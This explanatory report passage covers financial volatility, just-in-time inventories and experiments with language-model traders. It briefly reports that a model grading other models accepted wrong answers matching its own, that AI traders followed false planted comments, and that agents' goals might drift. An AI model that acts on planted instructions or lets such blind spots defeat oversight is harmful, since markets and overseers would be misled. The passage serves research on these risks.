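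In an article for VoxEU, a site where economists summarise their research, Gadea and colleagues report that they searched data from 1953 to 2013 for a second lasting change in volatility after the one in 1984 and found none. They then added up to 15 years of simulated data resembling the recession, and still found none in 10,000 attempts. But the test usually missed a change even when they raised the volatility of the added data to the pre-1984 level, so its failure to find one in the real data is weaker evidence that there was none than it first appears.

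Gadea and colleagues also found that growth during the 2008 recession was statistically indistinguishable from growth in recessions before 1984. But recoveries have weakened. Before 1984, the economy grew faster in the first year of an expansion than in later years, but since then the first year has been slower. Growth has therefore varied less, even though recessions have not become milder. Gadea and colleagues suggest that there may be a trade-off between low volatility and strong recoveries.

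The crisis was also much less damaging than the Great Depression. Unemployment rose by 5 percentage points, compared with more than 20 between 1929 and 1934. Furman attributed the smaller rise largely to the government's strong response. Too much else had changed for the comparison to be a fair test of policymakers' models, but it is evidence against the idea that modern economic management had made the worst outcomes more severe.

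The pandemic brought volatility back, at least briefly. Charles, Darné and Ferrara, in *Does the Great Recession imply the end of the Great Moderation?*, found that volatility had been low since 2011 but thought Covid-19 might change that permanently. According to the investment firm Aviva Investors (2022), output volatility had reached a post-war high by March 2022. *Stochastic Volatility-in-mean VARs with Time-Varying Skewness* ranks the pandemic among the largest peaks in American output volatility, alongside the world wars and the Great Depression.

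A few extreme quarters are enough to produce these peaks, so they don't show that the earlier calm had ended for good. Schwab Asset Management's *Great Moderation Era* argues that the era ended in 2021, but its evidence is about inflation rather than output. Because the original shock was a virus, the pandemic can show how well people's buffers held up, but not whether years of calm had led them to create a crisis.

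### Lean inventories

Just-in-time production gives a more direct test, because researchers can see when a company adopted it and how much inventory it held afterwards. Ortiz searched news reports and company filings for terms such as "just-in-time" and "zero inventory", and identified about 185 adopters among roughly 2,500 American manufacturers between 1971 and 2019.

After adopting just-in-time, companies held less stock and had steadier sales. They also sold about 9% more, and sales per worker rose by 7.5%. In a 2022 version of the study, Ortiz also linked just-in-time to managers' more precise forecasts of their own companies' earnings. That fits the first step of the general claim, though better management could explain both.

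To measure how exposed these companies were to shortages, Ortiz used the ratio of unfilled orders to new orders across American manufacturing. When this ratio rose by 1%, sales fell by about 0.24% at adopters and 0.16% at other manufacturers. With stricter controls, the extra fall for adopters was about 0.05 percentage points rather than 0.08.

The evidence from bad weather is weaker. The drop of about 9% in adopters' sales, relative to other companies, comes from comparing companies that shared a supplier in the same year, in a sample of only 172 companies. In a larger sample with looser controls, the extra drop was 2.5%, too small to distinguish from chance. Ortiz also had to use the location of each supplier's headquarters, because the data did not show where its factories were. He thinks this probably made the effect look smaller than it was.

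In Ortiz's model of two versions of the American economy, companies pay a fixed cost each time they order materials, and just-in-time lowers that cost. When the cost suddenly jumps, companies with little stock are the first to run short of materials. Ortiz chose a jump large enough to match the fall in American output in 2020. By the time both economies had recovered, the lean one had lost more than twice as much output as the other, a difference of slightly more than $300 billion.

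In normal times, people in the lean economy were better off by the equivalent of 0.38% more consumption every year. For a rough comparison, suppose a disruption on the scale of 2020 caused the lean economy to lose an extra 1.7% of output in the first year, and that this extra loss halved each year after that, for a total of 3.4% of one year's output. Such a disruption would have to happen about once every nine years to cancel out the gain. This treats lost output and lost consumption as equivalent, but it suggests that lean production is worthwhile if such shocks are rare.

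The size of the trade-off depends heavily on the method. In the 2022 version, Ortiz compared the modern economy with one that had no just-in-time production, and output fell only about 15% further in the lean economy. The reduction in the volatility of adopters' sales and employment was also smaller, at about 7% rather than 17% to 23%. Both versions find a trade-off, but the evidence that it exists is stronger than the evidence for any particular figure.

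Companies can also rebuild their buffers. Dunn and Leibovici (2023) found in *Supply Chain Disruptions and Inventory Dynamics* that firms seemed to have moved away from just-in-time and were holding large stocks of the materials and parts they use. Such changes don't always require a crisis. The Minneapolis Fed describes research by Carreras Valle on an earlier fall and rise in American inventories. Better technology helped companies cut their stocks, while growing imports from China, most of which arrive by sea, later led them to hold more. Together, these two changes explained 61% of the fall and 34% of the rise.

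## Experiments with AI models and AI traders

Researchers can't rerun August 2007 with different models to see whether the losses would have been smaller, but they can get closer to that test with AI systems. They can put the same questions to hundreds of models, or fill a simulated market with AI traders and change one condition at a time. Most of these experiments use large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text and can answer questions, explain their answers and place trades.

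The experiments mainly concern monoculture and crowding, and some test whether more capable models tend to make the same mistakes or the same trades.

### Wrong answers in common

Two accurate models agree on most questions simply because both are right. To isolate shared mistakes, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, looked only at multiple-choice questions that both models in a pair had answered wrongly. They counted how often the two had picked the same wrong answer, using results from two public leaderboards:

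| | Hugging Face | Helm |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 349 | 71 |
| Questions | 12,032 | 14,042 |
| Same wrong answer, average pair | 42% | 60% |
| Same wrong answer by chance | 13% | 33% |

The chance rates differ because most of the Hugging Face questions offered ten answers, while those on Helm offered four.

Nearly every pair agreed more often than chance would predict. Some pairs are closely related, such as two Meta models that gave the same wrong answer 97% of the time. A Google model and one from the company Writer did so more than 99% of the time, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them. A buyer may therefore be able to get fewer independent opinions than there are models on sale.

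More accurate models shared more of their errors. On Helm, the estimates by Kim and colleagues imply that when two models of average accuracy from different companies are both wrong, they give the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with about 74% if each model is one standard deviation more accurate. On Hugging Face, the rate rises only from 40% to 45% in the same comparison, which is less than the effect of sharing a basic design.

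Goel and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in *Great Models Think Alike and This Undermines AI Oversight* (2025). Their measure also accounts for the probability that each model assigned to every possible answer, not just the answer it chose. "AI oversight" in the title means using one AI model to check another. Kim and colleagues tested this by marking the leaderboard answers with a model instead of the official key. The marker inflated weaker models' scores because it accepted wrong answers that matched its own.

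### Harder questions and faulty answer keys

Part of the rise in agreement could come from the questions. Suppose a test has 1,000 questions with four possible answers each. On 100 of them, one wrong answer is so tempting that every model chooses it. On the rest, a model that makes a mistake picks one of the three wrong answers at random.

| | Two weak models | Two strong models |
|---|---|---|
| Tempting questions both get wrong | 100 | 100 |
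| Other questions both get wrong | 200 | 20 |
| Same wrong answer | 167 | 107 |
| Agreement when both are wrong | 56% | 89% |

Agreement rises steeply even though strong and weak models treat the tempting questions exactly the same way. This happens because strong models make fewer mistakes elsewhere, so the tempting questions make up more of their remaining mistakes. Faulty answer keys have a similar effect, because when the official answer is wrong, all the models that give the true answer appear to share an error.

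In this example, the number of shared errors falls by more than a third, so people who relied on the strong models would be better off even as a group. A higher rate of agreement on errors is therefore weak evidence of greater fragility unless the number of shared errors also rises.

Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate how well résumés matched job descriptions. The models' errors, measured against human ratings, had a correlation of roughly 0.65 with each other. In a simulation of 20 firms that each used a randomly chosen model and interviewed the top quarter of applicants, about 20% of applicants got no interviews. If the firms had chosen applicants at random, 0.3% would have got none. But random choice is a poor comparison, because 20 careful and independent recruiters would also all reject some unsuitable applicants.

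### Similar trading by capable models

In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026), Ross, So and colleagues made the most direct test of the claim with AI traders. They asked seven language models how they would trade in 64 scenarios, which differed in the asset's price and true value, recent price trends, volatility and analysts' opinions.

A trader who sees a price of $100 and a true value of $120 should buy. Ross and colleagues estimated how strongly each model responded to such gaps, removed that part of its trading, and measured how closely the rest matched that of the other models. The match was closer between models that scored higher on general tests of ability. Depending on the test, ability and a shared provider together explained 48% or 58% of the variation in how closely pairs of models matched.

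The calculated variance of this remaining behaviour falls from 0.021 for one model to a minimum of 0.010 when a very large number of models are averaged. About half of the variance therefore comes from the part that the models share, which averaging cannot remove.

The evidence that this similarity grows with ability is weak. Seven models make 21 pairs, but each model appears in six of them, so one unusual weak model could lower six of the 21 correlations. An ordinary regression treats the pairs as independent and makes the result look more certain than it is. Ross and colleagues also found that sharing a provider made no significant difference, but they list two models from each of four providers, so any seven of those eight models include only three pairs from the same provider. Kim and colleagues studied far more models and found that those from the same provider shared more errors.

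The remaining behaviour may also include good judgment, as Ross and colleagues acknowledge. They removed only the response to the gap between price and value, but a sensible trader might also respond to trends, volatility or analysts' opinions. If capable models all use this extra information well, their trading will be similar for a good reason.

A drop in random trading could produce the same pattern. Suppose two weak models share a habit with a variance of 1, and each adds random noise with a variance of 1. Their correlation is 0.5. If two stronger models have the same habit but only a quarter as much noise variance, their correlation is 0.8, even though the shared habit is no larger and each model is more reliable. Ross and colleagues accept that greater ability can raise the correlation while reducing the total variance. They give only one figure for the shared part across all the models,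 so their results don't show that it grows with ability.

### Accurate prices and false commentary

Next, Ross and colleagues simulated a market in a single asset. Its true value starts at 100, jumps to 120 a third of the way through and drops to 90 after two-thirds. In each run, copies of one language model trade alongside "noise traders", who buy and sell at random. After each round, the price changes by

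*δ* × (purchases − sales)/*N*

where *N* is the number of traders and *δ* is larger in a less liquid market.

Prices stayed closer to the true value as AI traders replaced noise traders. With only AI traders, the results were:

| Model | Units traded per point of mispricing | Average pricing error |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite | 1.51 | 1.33 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.25 | 1.69 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.15 | 2.10 |

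Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest general ability of the three but left the largest error, because it traded more cautiously. All the AI traders received a slightly noisy estimate of the true value, so the experiment shows that they trade towards a value they are given, but not that they can work one out themselves.

In the final experiment, every AI trader also read eight comments in each round. When the comments were ordinary market talk with mixed views, prices remained more accurate than in a market of noise traders. When all eight claimed that the estimate of true value was 25% to 30% too high, pricing errors grew with the number of AI traders. In a market with only AI traders, the errors were five to seven times as large as in a market with only noise traders.

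With ordinary comments, every order moved the price towards the true value, but false comments reduced the share of orders that did so to 68% for Gemini, 54% for Haiku and 42% for Sonnet. Adding more copies of the same model made the problem worse, because they had all read the same comments.

However, the comments spread a false rumour and also told the traders to use the lower value. A trader who believes the estimate of 120 is 25% to 30% too high should value the asset at between 92 and 96, so selling at 100 makes sense. A market full of such traders will price the asset more than 20 points too low. The experiment shows how much damage a false instruction can do when everyone follows it, but not that the models would have made the same mistake on their own.

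Noise traders are an easy benchmark because they ignore the comments. Ross and colleagues didn't test human traders, who might also have believed eight unanimous sources. Each market contained copies of only one language model, so the results don't depend on whether different capable models behave alike.

None of the models is among the strongest available in late 2026. A stronger one might give less weight to eight comments that all push the same way, or it might follow the instruction more reliably. Ross and colleagues accept that a market with one asset and simplified liquidity leaves out much that could weaken or strengthen the effect.

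### A run on an investment fund

In *Ex Machina*, a European Central Bank working paper, Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues found that AI traders that are identical copies of one model don't always make the same choices, even when they have the same information.

They simulated a fund with 50 investors, 30 of whom choose whether to withdraw their money early or stay. An investor who withdraws gets 1. To pay each of these investors, the fund has to sell assets worth 1.25, and those who stay bear the loss. If *W* investors withdraw, each one who stays gets

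2*θ* × (50 − 1.25*W*)/(50 − *W*)

where *θ*, between 0 and 1, measures the strength of the fund's investments. When *θ* is 0.6, staying pays 1.2 if nobody withdraws, 1 if 20 others do and about 0.79 if 29 others do. The best choice therefore depends on what the other investors do. Below a *θ* of 0.5, withdrawing is always better, and above about 0.77, staying is always better.

Some of the simulated investors used Q-learning, a simple form of trial-and-error learning. A Q-learning investor keeps a score for each choice and moves it a tenth of the way towards each new payoff. It usually makes the choice with the higher score and experiments less as training goes on.

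These investors all withdrew when *θ* was below about 0.56 and all stayed when it was higher. Anand and colleagues then added a risk of default, so that staying had a probability *θ* of paying twice as much as withdrawing and otherwise paid nothing, before any losses from other people's withdrawals. The average payoff was the same as before, but the Q-learning investors now withdrew even at values of *θ* where staying was always better on average.

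Suppose *θ* is 0.8 and everyone stays, so the average payoff is 1.6. If an investor's score for staying is also 1.6, five defaults in a row reduce it to 1.6 × 0.9⁵, or about 0.94. Withdrawing, which always pays 1, now looks better. The investor then rarely stays, so it rarely gets the good payoffs that would correct its score. The chance of five defaults in a row is only about 1 in 3,000, but the investors trained for 500,000 rounds. Each withdrawal also reduced what the others got for staying.

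Psychologists call this the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's cat, which sat on a hot stove lid once and then avoided cold ones too. Slower learning only delayed the withdrawals, but they became less common when investors got some of their money back after a default.

The language-model investors were 30 copies of DeepSeek's R1, with identical instructions and randomness set to the minimum. Default risk hardly affected them because they calculated the average payoff instead of learning from losses. But when *θ* was between 0.5 and 0.77, some copies withdrew and others stayed.

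Anand and colleagues used another language model to analyse the copies' written reasoning. The copies had correctly calculated how many withdrawals would make staying a mistake, but they made different assumptions about the other investors. Some assumed that everyone would stay, while others gave equal odds to each choice or prepared for the worst. Tiny numerical differences between runs apparently led them to different assumptions.

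Such disagreement can prevent a full run, but all 30 investors would have done better if they had all stayed, and the outcome was hard to predict. The copies became more consistent when each received its own slightly inaccurate estimate of *θ*. They then all used the same kind of rule, withdrawing if their estimate fell below a certain level. With *θ* at 0.55, 16 withdrew and 14 stayed because their estimates differed.

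*Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence* (Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026) suggests such private information as a possible remedy for unpredictable behaviour. This remedy may work less well when news is public, because if every copy used the same rule and read the same bad report, they would presumably all withdraw together.

### Shared opinions and shared risk rules

*Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (Kohli, 2026) examines whether AI advisers cause more damage when they have similar opinions or when they follow similar risk rules. The simulation uses daily returns from 1990 to 2022 on the shares of 20 large American companies. The advisers manage part of the market. They form opinions about each share, adjust their clients' portfolios and run an automatic risk check every day.

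For half the clients, the risk check is meant to keep volatility below a target. If the target is 12% and measured volatility rises from 12% to 24%, the adviser halves the client's shareholdings. For 30% of clients, the adviser halves shareholdings after a loss of 15%. Either rule may suit an individual client, but advisers who measure volatility the same way will all sell at the same time, much as banks do under VaR limits.

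Kohli measured how far the advisers' own trades pushed down the share index over five days, in a case worse than 99% of periods. The fall was about 1.4% when the advisers managed 5% of the market and about 2.2% when they managed 15%. Yet ordinary volatility barely changed, from 19.5% a year without the advisers to 19.7% when they managed 15% of the market, so anyone who judged the system by its daily movements would have missed the added fragility.

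In the main simulation, one company supplies the AI model for about 80% of clients. Kohli tested several changes to see which would reduce the worst falls:

| Change | Effect on the worst falls |
|---|---|
| Ten equal model providers | No measurable effect |
| Spreading each trade over five days | −24% |
| A brake on heavy trading by AI advisers | −35% |
| Different settings for each client's risk rules | −52% |
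| The last three together | −63% |

Once the advisers' trades pass 20% of normal daily volume, the brake limits them to 10%. The three measures together had no measurable cost for clients, and they reduced the worst falls by 59% to 70% under 14 other sets of assumptions.

More providers didn't help, because opinions about individual shares mostly lead clients to sell one share and buy another, which hardly moves the market as a whole. The risk rules, however, make clients sell everything at once.

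The number of providers did matter when one of them spread false information. The same pessimistic error caused a fall of about 1.05% when it affected a provider with 80% of clients, but only 0.19% when the provider had 10%. Having more providers gave no protection if the error reached all of them.

Kohli also compared these advisers with older automated advisers that had the same opinions but reviewed each client only once a month. The worst falls were about 1.5 to 1.9 times larger with the new advisers. This comparison nearly tests the general claim, because the new advisers react faster and are in that sense the better model. But the older advisers also reviewed different clients on different days, so speed may not explain the whole difference. The estimates are also imprecise. With 5% of the market under AI management, the ratio was 1.82, give or take 0.79.

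In a replay of 2020 with 10% of the market under AI management, the advisers deepened a fall of about 40% by 8.6 percentage points. But in a replay of 2008, they reduced the maximum fall by about 1.5 percentage points, because they had sold early and started buying again before the market reached bottom.

Kohli's advisers follow fixed rules and are not language models. The similarity of their opinions is taken from the estimate by Ross and colleagues, so it isn't independent evidence that AI models give similar opinions. Except in the test of false information, the advisers mainly give opinions about which shares to prefer. Real language models might also all rate shares in general as too risky, in which case having more providers could matter more. The simulation also leaves out investors who might deliberately buy when the advisers were selling.

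### Herding and its absence

Traders herd when they ignore their own information and follow the crowd. In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI: Taming the Animal Spirits*, Hansen and Lee (2026) repeated a 2009 experiment on herding, using language models in place of the original financial professionals.

The asset in the experiment starts at a price of 50. In one version, there is a 15% chance that news has changed its value to either 0 or 100. If so, most traders receive a private signal that is right 70% of the time. They can also see what earlier traders did. The price responds slowly to those trades because the market maker doesn't know whether there has been news. Following the crowd can therefore be profitable.

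| | Professionals | AI traders | AI traders guided to maximise profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always followed their own signal | 51% | 97% | 19% |
| Herded | 6% | 0% | 47% |

Hansen and Lee conclude that AI trading could reduce herding and the price bubbles it causes. But the AI traders avoided herding largely because they overlooked useful information. In one case, four earlier traders had bought and one had sold, and the price was 62. Given those trades, the asset's expected value was 83 even for a trader with a bad signal. Claude 3.7 Sonnet used only its signal, valued the asset at 30 and chose to sell.

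When Hansen and Lee guided the models towards the most profitable choice, the models' average expected profit rose from 3.80 to 14.95 per decision, and they herded in almost half of their decisions. Better trading made the models more alike, which fits the early steps of the claim that better models can make a system more fragile. However, this kind of herding also brings other traders' information into the price.

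In another test, the models followed their signals 99% of the time when green meant good news and red meant bad news. When Hansen and Lee swapped the colours, the rate fell to 51%, and in a quarter of decisions the models did the opposite of what their signals implied. A bias like this could lead many traders to make the same error at the same time.

The four models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may make better use of earlier trades without guidance. The experiment also gives each trader a separate private signal. In real markets, many AI traders may read the same news, which could make them act alike even if none copies the others.

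*Can Large Language Models Trade?* (Lopez-Lira, 2025) describes a more realistic market with an order book and eight traders that all used OpenAI's GPT-4o. Each round, the asset paid an average dividend of $1.40 and cash earned 5%, so the asset was worth $1.40/0.05, or $28. The price rose towards $28 when trading began at $14, but when trading began at $56, the price was still far above $28 after 15 rounds.

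This may not mean that AI traders are better at correcting low prices than high ones, because two of Lopez-Lira's design choices made high prices harder to correct. Two of the eight traders were told to be optimistic and none to be pessimistic, and the rules didn't allow short selling. The traders also followed their instructions even when doing so lost them money, so an unsuitable instruction that many of them shared could be costly. Lopez-Lira warns that traders based on similar models might react in similar ways, but did not measure this.

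*Dissecting AI Trading* (2026) also simulated a market made up entirely of AI traders and found pronounced biases in their behaviour. Changing the traders' instructions could make the market more stable. *Machine Spirits* (2026) questions the experiments in which AI traders calm a market, because the traders in them may have been too similar. A mixture of different AI models might be less stable, which is the opposite of the usual worry that a monoculture of similar models makes a market fragile.

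### Tests without results

The BIS has begun a larger test, *Project Logos* (2026), with the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank. It will have language models manage investment portfolios in a simulated market and compare them with managers that follow fixed rules. The aim is to find out how the models use information and respond to limits over time, and which conditions make their decisions more or less alike. In June 2026 the BIS listed the project as ongoing and had published no results.

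In *Representation Homogeneity and Systemic Instability in AI-Dominated Financial Markets*, Qiu and Han (2026) propose a test of whether AI traders can seem diverse in calm markets but act alike under stress. They would compare two groups of traders, with forecasts that normally vary as much within one group as within the other. In one group, the traders would process market data in similar ways, so a large shock might push their forecasts together. The paper reports no results from this experiment. If shocks do have this effect, tests on ordinary questions, such as those by Kim and colleagues, would understate how alike models become in a crisis.

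### Why the experiments disagree

In several of these experiments, AI traders made prices more accurate when they had good information. The danger came when one false message, learning method or risk rule affected many of them at once. The results conflict over how much it matters that traders use the same model. The designs explain much of the conflict:

| | What the AI traders know | What they can do | Main result |
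|---|---|---|---|
| Ross and colleagues | The same estimate and comments | Trade one asset | Prices are accurate or badly wrong, depending on the comments |
| Anand and colleagues | The same facts about the fund, but not what others will do | Withdraw or stay | Copies of one language model disagree |
| Hansen and Lee | A private signal and earlier trades | Trade one asset | Little herding unless guided to maximise profit |
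| Kohli | Similar opinions and the same measure of volatility | Trade 20 shares | Shared risk rules cause market-wide selling |

The number of assets explains much of why Ross and colleagues' results differ from Kohli's. With only one asset, any shared opinion moves the whole market, whereas traders with 20 can disagree with the market price of one share without wanting to sell the rest.

Copies of one language model disagreed in the fund experiment because the facts supported more than one reasonable choice. Traders in Ross and colleagues' simulated market had much less room to disagree, because each received an estimate of the right price and the false comments included instructions for changing it. The Q-learning investors received no such instructions, but they had all learned to avoid the same kind of loss.

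These four experiments test only part of the general claim. They show how AI traders might come to act alike, but their traders don't borrow more after a long run of good results, and no lender becomes less careful. None of them runs the same market with an older and a newer version of one AI model and compares the worst losses. Kohli's comparison with monthly advisers comes closest, but it keeps the opinions the same and changes only the way of acting on them.

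## AI in financial markets today

Real markets have few traders like the language-model agents in those experiments, but they have a great deal of automated trading, and a headline figure for "AI trading" may count all of it. According to Adrian's speech *Artificial intelligence and Financial Stability* (2026), models already drive much of the trading in shares, currencies and the most heavily traded government bonds. These models range from fixed rules to machine learning, and firms used them long before chatbots existed.

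### Three kinds of automation

The Financial Markets Standards Board, a body led by market participants, discussed with its members how they use AI in trading. FMSB's *AI in Trading* (2026) describes methods that fall roughly into three kinds:

| Kind | Example | Role in trading, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Older algorithms | A fixed rule that splits a large order into small ones | Widespread |
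| Machine learning | A model that learns from past trades to forecast prices or volume | Common, usually as one part of a larger system |
| Generative AI, including language-model agents | A program that reads news, forms a plan and places orders | Not known to trade directly |

Suppose a fund wants to sell 10,000 shares during the day, in proportion to the market's trading volume. A machine-learning model forecasts that 30% of the day's trading will happen in the last hour, so a fixed rule saves 3,000 shares for that hour. If the forecast were 20%, the rule would save 2,000. The AI affects the timing of the sales, but a person decided to sell and the fixed rule places the orders. Other systems use AI to choose which exchange receives an order. In both cases, orders must meet separate limits on price, order size and total holdings before they reach the market.

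FMSB concludes that humans supervise all AI currently used in trading. Its members have an interest in reassuring regulators, so this is better evidence of common practice than of what the most secretive funds do.

### What the surveys counted

The latest published figures for Britain, from November 2024, are in *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services*, a survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority. It found that 75% of firms used AI, up from 58% in 2022. Foundation models, which include large language models, made up 17% of the uses that firms reported. Tech Monitor reports that foundation models were most common in operations and IT, and that 55% of all AI uses involved some automated decision-making.

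These are percentages of firms and uses, not of money or trades. A bank that uses AI only to flag suspicious card payments is part of the 75%.

A third of the AI uses came from outside suppliers. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2024) notes that the top three suppliers accounted for 73% of the cloud providers that firms named, 44% of the model providers and 33% of the data providers. Dependence on a few cloud companies mainly creates a risk that many firms will lose a service at once, since two banks can rent computers from the same company and still run different models. The figure for model providers is more relevant to shared errors, although it doesn't show how heavily firms relied on each supplier.

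Figures for the European Union are older. In *Artificial intelligence and systemic risk*, Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues (2025) cite a spring 2023 survey of 85 banks, most of which neither used AI nor planned to soon. They caution that these figures were probably already out of date. In a 2024 survey of insurers, half used AI in non-life insurance and 24% in life insurance.

Financial firms worldwide use AI mainly for internal operations, according to SME Finance Forum's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026), a summary of research by the University of Cambridge and several international bodies. The Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit group, reported in June 2026 that 62% of financial firms had deployed AI agents and that 93% of those firms gave the agents autonomy, according to CIO Dive. That is about 58% of all the firms, but it would include firms whose agents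 only sort customers' emails as well as firms whose agents trade.

### Why supervisors worry

In her June 2026 speech *Agents of change*, Sarah Breeden of the Bank of England agreed with FMSB's review that trading firms mostly use autonomous AI for lower-risk tasks such as research, but said this could change quickly (Breeden, 2026). She relied on that review for her account of current use, so the two are not independent evidence. The Bank's Financial Policy Committee also expects the risks to increase, potentially rapidly, as firms deploy more advanced AI.

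Breeden worries that AI trading agents might respond in similar ways to the same trigger, which would amplify price moves in a market already under stress. Their goals might also drift from what their owners intended. She therefore wants supervisors to ask whether they can observe and contain the combined behaviour of many models, as well as whether each firm uses its own models sensibly. But she described AI-assisted cyberattacks as the most immediate threat to financial stability.

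Cecchetti and colleagues, writing for the scientific committee of the European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB), come closest to the general claim that better models can make a system more fragile. They argue that if AI outperforms people in good times, people could trust it too much and take more risks. AI trained on data with few disasters may also make the worst outcomes look less likely than they are. As evidence of excessive trust, they cite research in which people followed advice they knew came from AI, even when it conflicted with other information they had and with their own interests. This research supports the claim about trust, but it doesn't show that banks with better AI borrow more.

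Uniformity is also a concern, though it is older than modern AI. Four suppliers already have more than half the market for financial risk-management systems. The ESRB report classifies AI's features by the types of systemic risk they could affect, without estimating how large those risks are.

Breeden asks whether markets need safeguards, such as circuit breakers or kill switches, that could limit or halt trading across a whole market if faulty AI models caused a collapse. In the ESRB report, Cecchetti and colleagues suggest that circuit breakers may need to cover more of the financial system and operate more often, probably with the help of AI. They accept that a badly designed rule could make prices less stable near its limit or drive trading to other countries.

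Adrian also warns that generative AI lets firms write and test trading strategies faster, which could bring rapid automated trading to assets that few people buy and sell. Many of these assets trade privately between dealers, so there may be no central exchange that could halt trading.

### How AI could make finance safer

AI may help firms find dangers that their existing models miss. Adrian expects it to detect fraud, unusual behaviour by employees, weaknesses in computer security and risks hidden in complicated trading portfolios. Cecchetti and colleagues think it could also help firms work through possible disasters and estimate rare losses, which VaR describes worst.

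Supervisors could also benefit from AI. Cecchetti and colleagues say it could provide earlier warnings, more varied stress tests and simulations of large networks of firms. Breeden suggests a "digital twin" of the financial system, a detailed simulation of how its members affect one another. These tools address a problem no single firm can solve. In August 2007, few quantitative funds knew how many others held the same shares, but a supervisor with records of everyone's positions might have seen the overlap before the selling began.

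Better use of information could also keep prices closer to what assets are worth. *AI in Capital Markets* (2026), a study by the Dutch markets regulator AFM, lists more accurate prices and better-informed investment decisions among AI's benefits, but also lists the danger of similar models reinforcing one another. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), an international body that coordinates financial regulators, goes further, arguing that responsible adoption of AI reduces risks to the financial system as a whole. In June 2026 it proposed 12 practices for firms to follow.

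Today's safeguards do not depend on understanding how an AI model reaches its answers. A cap on order size works the same way whether a person, a fixed rule or a neural network chose the order. Partly for this reason, FMSB sees no clear need for separate rules for AI in trading. Cecchetti and colleagues also think existing policy tools are probably sufficient, provided regulators adjust them for greater speed and scale.

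AI has shown little sign yet of producing the spectacular results that might encourage excessive trust in it. The few European investment funds that advertise their use of AI have performed no better or worse than similar funds, according to the EU's markets regulator, and investors have at times withdrawn money from them. Similar returns do not rule out crowding, because the funds could still hold the same shares.

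Most of these benefits and most of the dangers are still expectations, but Ellul and Yerramilli's study of American banks gives some reason to take the benefits seriously.

### Trading during ChatGPT outages

Researchers can use chatbot outages to study how chatbots affect real trading. Investors don't choose when an outage happens, so a sudden change in trading during one is more likely to be due to the loss of the chatbot than to market news.

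Chong's *Generative AI and the stock market* describes an early study in which Cheng Qiang, Lin Pengkai and Zhao Yue examined eight ChatGPT outages during American trading hours in 2023. The outages lasted about two hours on average. Trading volume fell by roughly 10%, and it fell more among professional investors than among individuals. The drop began about 30 minutes after an outage started, which suggests that investors were using ChatGPT for analysis rather than to place orders.

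*When ChatGPT Stops Talking* (He, 2026) studied 21 ChatGPT outages in 2023 and 2024, focusing on individual investors. It compared trading in 2,340 American stocks during each outage with their trading at the same time of day over the previous five trading days.

| | Change during outages |
|---|---|
| Individual investors' trading volume | −5.6% |
| Effect of a trade on the share price | −15% |
| Overall volatility within five minutes | −9.0% |
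| Volatility common to the whole market | −27.5% |

Shares also moved together less during ChatGPT outages, when a single common pattern explained 11.4% of the variation in five-minute returns, compared with 17.0% at normal times. He concludes that ChatGPT makes investors' beliefs more alike, so that errors which would otherwise cancel out affect the whole market.

Cheng, Lin and Zhao also found smaller price effects and less volatility during outages, but they interpret this as a sign that fewer well-informed investors were trading. Both interpretations are possible, because prices can move when investors trade on good information or when many of them make the same mistake.

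Prices should stay where good information puts them but return after an overreaction, so later price movements are one way to tell the two apart. At normal times, He found that heavy selling by individuals was followed by further price falls over the next few minutes and a rebound within three to five days. She found no such reversal after heavy buying. The rebound after selling supports her explanation, but the difference between normal times and ChatGPT outages was only weakly significant. She also had no records of what investors asked ChatGPT or which accounts had used it.

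*Large Language Models, Price Discovery, and the Limits to Adoption* offers a way to reconcile the two views. It reports that prices absorbed information more slowly during chatbot outages, which implies that chatbots normally help. In its mathematical model, however, wider use first makes the market more efficient and then less so, as shared errors begin to outweigh the extra information. This is the same trade-off as in the formula for investors' average error. The outages show a benefit at the level of use at that time, but not where the turning point is.

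Studies that don't rely on the outages also give mixed results. In *How Stock Market Participants Use Generative Artificial Intelligence*, Ecker, Li and colleagues (2025) studied investors' questions to a large Chinese AI provider and linked use of its AI to better-informed trading but lower liquidity. Peng and co-authors found that AI-written posts improved pricing on Seeking Alpha, an investment site with editors, but encouraged uninformed trading on the unmoderated forum WallStreetBets.

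If He is right, chatbots make ordinary days more volatile, whereas the general claim is that ordinary days become calmer. Researchers also can't tell from brief outages whether investors who trust a chatbot gradually borrow more or keep less cash.

### The losses at Situational Awareness in July 2026

The hedge fund Situational Awareness lost 67% in July 2026, as Sen and Saini (2026) reported for Reuters. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had launched it in 2024 to invest in companies that stood to gain from AI. The fund's losses are not in themselves evidence about AI trading, because a fund can invest in AI companies without using AI to choose its investments.

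Situational Awareness's investments included makers of memory chips, a fuel-cell company and a cloud-computing provider, according to *Citadel Buys Situational Awareness's Stock Portfolio After Big Losses in AI* (Zuckerman, Rudegeair and Gardizy, 2026). Although these businesses differ, they all depended partly on continued spending on AI, and their shares all fell sharply that month. Other investors had been following the fund's moves closely, much as rivals had copied LTCM.

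The fund had also borrowed heavily. As share prices fell, its lenders demanded more cash, and it began to sell. Ken Griffin's firm Citadel then bought most of the publicly traded shares the fund held (Parmar, Doherty and White, 2026, *SEC subpoenas Wall Street banks over Situational Awareness*). In a letter to investors, Aschenbrenner wrote that liquidity had "dried up" and that shares publicly associated with the fund had come under extra pressure. He compared this to a bank run, as MacKenzie did in describing LTCM's last weeks.

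Leverage can turn an ordinary fall in a volatile sector into a 67% loss of a fund's capital. At a leverage of 2, this happens if the fund's assets fall by 33.5%. At a leverage of 3, a fall of about 22% is enough.

The fund was still up 80% for the year at the end of July. An investment of $100 at the start of January would have grown to about $545 by the end of June and fallen to $180 a month later. Gains that large are a more obvious source of confidence than a better risk model. The fund and its lenders may well have used models to set their limits, and Aschenbrenner mentioned trying to stay within the fund's "risk parameters". But the Reuters and Bloomberg reports attribute the losses to falling AI shares, borrowing and margin calls, and neither mentions a trading model. A shared investment idea and leverage are enough to explain the losses.

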